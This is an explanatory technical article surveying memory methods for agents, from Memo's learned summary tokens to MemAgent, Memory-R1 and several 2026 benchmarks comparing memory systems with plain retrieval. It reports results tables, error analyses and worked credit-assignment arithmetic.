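The agent in *Memo* is a small transformer that controls a simulated robot and summarizes its experience as learned vectors instead of words. It divides this experience into segments of 256 steps, with one token per step. At the end of each segment, the transformer processes 32 trained prompt vectors together with the segment and all earlier summaries, and its outputs at those 32 positions become the new summary tokens. From then on, the agent can attend to the summaries and the current segment, but not older observations.

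The summaries accumulate, so the cache still grows, but more slowly. After 32,000 steps, the agent has 4,000 summary tokens instead of 32,000 observation tokens. Its cache took up 51.8 MB, compared with 546.5 MB for a transformer that kept everything. Each step also needed less than a quarter of the computation.

The whole transformer, including the prompt vectors, learns from reward, while the image encoder stays frozen. Gradients from a late action can flow back through every summary in the 4,096-step training window. After each policy update, the agent recomputes its cache and summaries so that they match the updated model.

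In the main task, the robot has to find one named object after another in an unfamiliar house. The objects stay where they are, so it helps to remember earlier searches. The agent with summaries had a 7.5% higher success rate on average than the transformer with the full history. A version that could attend only to the current search did much worse than either. On two simpler memory tasks, the agent with summaries matched the transformer with the full history.

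Compression may have helped in the house task partly because the tests ran nearly eight times as long as the training window. Both agents improved for about 10,000 steps and then declined, and the full-history transformer lost more of its success rate. After further training with a 16,384-step window, the full-history transformer maintained its performance up to at least twice that length. The summarizing agent began to decline at 1.5 times the window length, though it still reached a higher peak.

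The design is sensitive to its settings. Summaries of 32 tokens worked better than summaries of 16, and summaries of 64 worked worst. Training also needed segments of varying length. When each new summary replaced the last one instead of being added to it, the success rate was about 5% lower, even with a summary twice as large.

### A page of text that the model rewrites

Some language-model agents replace the old summary with a new one. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about documents far longer than its context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk, it writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens in place of the old one, and at the end it answers from the question and the memory alone. The question is in the context during reading, so the model can select what to keep based on it. The task is harder for an agent that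 has to store facts before it can tell which ones it will need.

One training step begins with 16 attempts at the same question. A typical training document has about 28,000 tokens, so each attempt consists of six memory rewrites and an answer. A simple program checks the answer and gives the attempt a reward R of 1 or 0. With R̄ as the average reward of the 16 attempts, the advantage of an attempt is

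A = R − R̄

If four attempts are correct, R̄ is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. The learner assigns this number to every token of the attempt, in the six rewrites as well as the answer. It then changes the weights to increase the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits ρ to a range around 1, which keeps a single update from changing the model too much.

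No gradient passes through the memory, because it consists of sampled words. Writing is an action, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' agents, and only the shared reward connects an early rewrite to the answer. This credit doesn't shrink with distance as discounted reward does, but it is noisy. Suppose half of the attempts record the right fact in the second rewrite, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the others. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. When an attempt records the fact but loses it in the fifth rewrite and fails, the second rewrite still gets an advantage of −0.25. Averaged over many attempts, recording the fact has an advantage of 0.15 and missing it has an advantage of −0.15.

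The table shows accuracy on questions that require combining facts from different articles. The base model is Qwen2.5-14B, from 2024. Plain retrieval gives the model the eight articles most similar to the question.

| Document length in tokens | 7,000 | 224,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, full document | 75.0 | 21.9 | 2.3 | – |
| Base model, plain retrieval | 78.1 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
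| Trained rewriting | 80.5 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

The base model's collapse no longer matters much. The model could take in at most 120,000 tokens, so it never received the longer documents in full. Plain retrieval avoids most of the collapse without any training. Each test has only 128 questions, so a lead of one or two points means little, but the trained model was clearly ahead at 3.5 million tokens. Part of that lead may come from training on similar questions, which the retrieval reader didn't have.

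With the reading procedure alone and no reinforcement learning, accuracy still fell substantially as documents grew longer. On a set of shorter documents, the procedure brought little benefit or even lowered scores.

Yu and colleagues also traced some failures of the trained model. In one, it filled its memory with the headquarters of irrelevant companies. When it found the right company, Tata Consultancy Services, it added the entry at the end, where the length limit cut it off. A later rewrite gave Tata the headquarters of another company. In a second case, the model ignored the fact that an actor had a younger brother because it hadn't yet read that the question was about that actor, and it couldn't go back. In a third, the memory contained the correct population of a county, but the model had misinterpreted the question early on as being about the country.

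MEM1, also from 2025, trains reasoning and memory consolidation together, according to *Learning What to Remember* (2026).

### Learning to edit notes

An agent can make one small edit to its memory at a time instead of rewriting all of it. In *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model called the Memory Manager reads each new piece of information from a conversation and any related notes, then chooses whether to add a note, update one, delete one or do nothing. A second model, the Answer Agent, later receives the 60 notes most similar to a question, selects the relevant ones and answers. Both models are trained with reward, but the similarity search is not.

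The two models train separately. After the Memory Manager makes an edit, a frozen Answer Agent answers a question using the updated notes, and the edit earns a reward if the answer is right. This keeps the delay between edit and reward short, but an edit earns no reward for helping with questions that come much later.

In one conversation, a user adopted a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained manager mistook the second adoption for a contradiction, so it deleted the note about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated the existing note to include both dogs. In Shchendrigin and colleagues' terms, the untrained manager treated a case of experience fusion as rewriting.

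With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system scored 62.7 on a long-conversation benchmark, as judged by another language model. Mem0, which has the same four operations but no reward training, scored 45.7. A version that Yan and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-5 scored 58.8. They conclude that reinforcement learning is better than imitation, but only one of their two reinforcement learning algorithms outscored the imitation version. The other, PPO, scored 57.5. With a Qwen model, even the better algorithm was only 0.4 points ahead of imitation.

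Much of the improvement came from better use of the notes. Training the Answer Agent raised its score from 47.8 to 62.7 in one test. As in the earlier T-Maze calculation, better reading helps more when the writing is good. In another test, this training added 15.8 points with notes from a stronger model, but only 5.1 with notes from the Llama model.

Which memory operations matter depends on the task. During training on question answering, the agent in *AtomMem* (2026) came to read from memory less often and to create, update and delete more notes. Removing the update operation lowered performance substantially, but removing deletion had little effect, probably because the facts in these tasks rarely conflict. Both operations mattered more when the number of notes was capped.

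### Credit for individual edits

Later methods try to credit each memory action separately. Suppose the second of six rewrites records the answer and the other five leave it unchanged. MemAgent's training rewards all six equally. *Learning What to Remember* separates what each rewrite adds from the value it inherits from the previous memory, so the other five would get little credit. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a reward model to score every storage and retrieval action. This avoids waiting for the outcome, but the agent then depends on the accuracy of those scores.

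*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) judges a note by what happened to it after the agent wrote it. Because an agent may retrieve a note often without needing it, the method also checks the value of notes with interventions, such as deleting them. In a comparison of reward designs, scores rose from 63.4 to 70.2 and then to 77.5. The paper credits interventions with substantial gains beyond those from denser feedback alone.

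It is still hard to credit a memory operation for helping later tasks. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small table of learned values to choose memory operations. The paper acknowledges that tidying the memory may help later tasks without getting any credit.

### Repeating stored errors

Many agents store records of finished tasks and use the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the record is correct, but if it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and may then store the result as another example.

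A simple model shows why this is harmful. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks unaided but follows a stored record on 80% of them. A correct record leads to success 95% of the time and a wrong one never does. If all records are correct, the success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. If the agent stores every attempt, the share m of correct records settles where

m = 0.8 × 0.95m + 0.2 × 0.6

which gives m = 0.5. The agent ends up worse than it would be without memory.

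Xiong and colleagues tested one agent that answers questions about health records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies network attacks. All three used GPT-4o-mini without training its weights. The table shows success rates in percent. The correct-answer filter stores an attempt only if it agrees with the known solution, while the other filter relies on a language model's judgment. Deletion removes stored attempts that have led to poor results, according to the same filter.

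| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Language-model filter | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language-model filter and deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Correct-answer filter | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Correct-answer filter and deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Agents performed worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new. To test whether errors in the records were the cause, the experimenters let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between its performance with corrected and uncorrected records grew over time.

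Deletion helped only with a reliable judge. With the language-model filter, deletion lowered the score on two of the three tasks. The correct-answer filter is an upper limit, since an agent that knew the right answers wouldn't need the examples, but an agent could come close to it where tests or user feedback can reveal failures. Good filtering also saves space. When the health-records agent also deleted records it rarely retrieved, it scored 42.9 with 248 records, compared with 38.9 with 1,012 records and no deletion.

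### Agents with and without memory

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured separately how often memory helps and harms an agent. Gain is the agent's success rate with memory on tasks it usually fails without it, and Regression is its failure rate with memory on tasks it usually solves without it. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so they would fail a few of those tasks even without memory. To measure this, the researchers reran the agent without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Three earlier memory methods had a Regression about as high or higher.

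Regression resembles Memory Bias, except that the agents in Regression don't see the full state. So the only evidence that a task doesn't need memory is that the agent usually solves it without memory.

Lee and colleagues then examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judged that the agent had followed a stored item in 184 of them, or 52%. The item was wrong in 70 cases and didn't apply to the task in 41. In another 45 the agent misused a valid item, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. One stored rule, for example, was that a household task ends once an object is next to a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule.

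The WikiTrace system links each lesson to a record of the run it came from. The agent receives all the lessons and can open the linked files when a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. It finds a lesson through attention, then uses the link as a fixed address for the evidence. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, between 80.3 and 81.7 with the three earlier methods, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links added. Regression fell from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5% with the links. The links came with an instruction to check doubtful lessons, which may have contributed to the improvement.

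Other recent comparisons are less favorable to memory. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna without memory solved 48.2% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants. The paper's own method reached 52.2%, but every competing memory method scored below 48.2%. The best of them solved two fewer tasks than the agent without memory, so the result is better evidence that the competing methods didn't help than that they did harm. *Memory as Belief* (2026) also found no consistent gains from external memory across five benchmarks.

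### The cost of irrelevant history

Plain retrieval is a stricter baseline than no memory. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a search over the raw conversation. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, for GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort. Mem-T and Memory-R2 learn to manage memory through reinforcement learning.

| What the model receives | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
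|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| Full history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Only the relevant passages | 92.8 | 69.7 | – |
| Plain retrieval, one round | 82.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| Mem-T | 78.0 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| Memory-R2 | 79.0 | 44.2 | 22.9 |

The full history includes the relevant passages, so the difference between the second and third rows is how much the surrounding text lowered the score. The drop was 9 points on LongMemEval and 26 on PersonaMem-v2. Irrelevant context therefore still hurts a 2026 model, although its performance no longer collapses as Qwen2.5's did. On MINT-Eval, which requires combining more information, the full history gave the best result.

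Both trained systems scored below plain retrieval on the first two benchmarks, but Mem-T beat it on MINT-Eval. He et al. note that simple retrieval does so well on some popular benchmarks that memory systems have little room to improve on it.

In the experiments, memory systems did worse than raw search for two reasons. First, they dropped some information when writing notes. Of the facts sampled, 73% survived intact in Memory-R2's notes and 7% were missing entirely. Second, some of the information they kept was harder to find, because a system may split a fact across several notes, mix it with unrelated material or reword it so that it is less similar to the question. When the experimenters gave the model the right notes directly, it did nearly as well with notes from two of the systems as with the raw passages, so search was the main problem for those two.

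A store can also become cluttered as it grows. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that a retrieval agent did worse on earlier tasks after learning new ones, because its search began to return irrelevant past runs. Grouping similar runs reduced the problem.

### Where the failures occur

*WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory writing, maintenance, retrieval and use separately. The benchmark has 461 tasks, each spread over about 18 sessions of conversation or computer and robot use that include images. Annotations show which facts a system should store, which later change, which are distractions and which each question requires. The table gives percentages for five systems, all using GPT-5.4-nano.

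| System | Facts stored | Updates handled | Evidence retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 86.2 | 59.0 | 73.4 | 51.9 |
| M2A | 86.8 | 56.4 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| AUGUSTUS | 84.6 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| MemGPT | 85.2 | 58.2 | 85.0 | 57.8 |
| A-Mem | 52.5 | 58.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 |

The first four systems stored almost the same share of facts, but their answer scores differed by up to 16 points, roughly in line with how much evidence they retrieved. A-Mem stored far fewer facts and still answered more questions correctly than three of the others. It also rejected 59% of the distractions, compared with 23–29% for the rest. MemGPT retrieved 85% of the evidence but answered only 58% of the questions correctly, so many of its failures came after it had retrieved the evidence.

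Every system maintained its memory poorly. Most added new information without removing the outdated version. The update scores may also be too high. An update is supposed to count only if the old version is gone, but plain retrieval scored highest even though it normally deletes nothing.

DeepSeek V4 answered 69% of the questions with the full history in its context, more than any memory system. Claude Haiku 4.5, also given the full history, answered only 37%. The memory systems used a different, smaller model than DeepSeek V4, so DeepSeek's higher score doesn't show that full context is better. Liu and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to its larger context window. This is doubtful because they report an average of only about 9,100 tokens per task, though images may add to that.

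### What carries over from small agents

The arithmetic of attention, including dilution, also applies to language models because they use the same softmax, although a large model has many more heads and layers to make its search more precise. Language models also face the credit assignment problem, since an early note may help only much later.

A wrong note in an external store resembles a contaminated recurrent state only loosely. The note has no effect until the agent retrieves it, and it does not fade over time. Someone can also read the note and delete it, which cannot be done with a single error in a recurrent state.

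Following stored examples resembles the copycat problem in imitation learning, but the causes differ. A language model follows the examples in its context without its weights changing, so better examples can correct its behavior immediately, while an imitator needs retraining.

The results on rewriting are the hardest to transfer to language models, because a small agent has to learn how to overwrite a vector, whereas a language model with an update command can replace any note exactly. The manager that deleted the note about Buddy made the edit correctly but misinterpreted "another dog".
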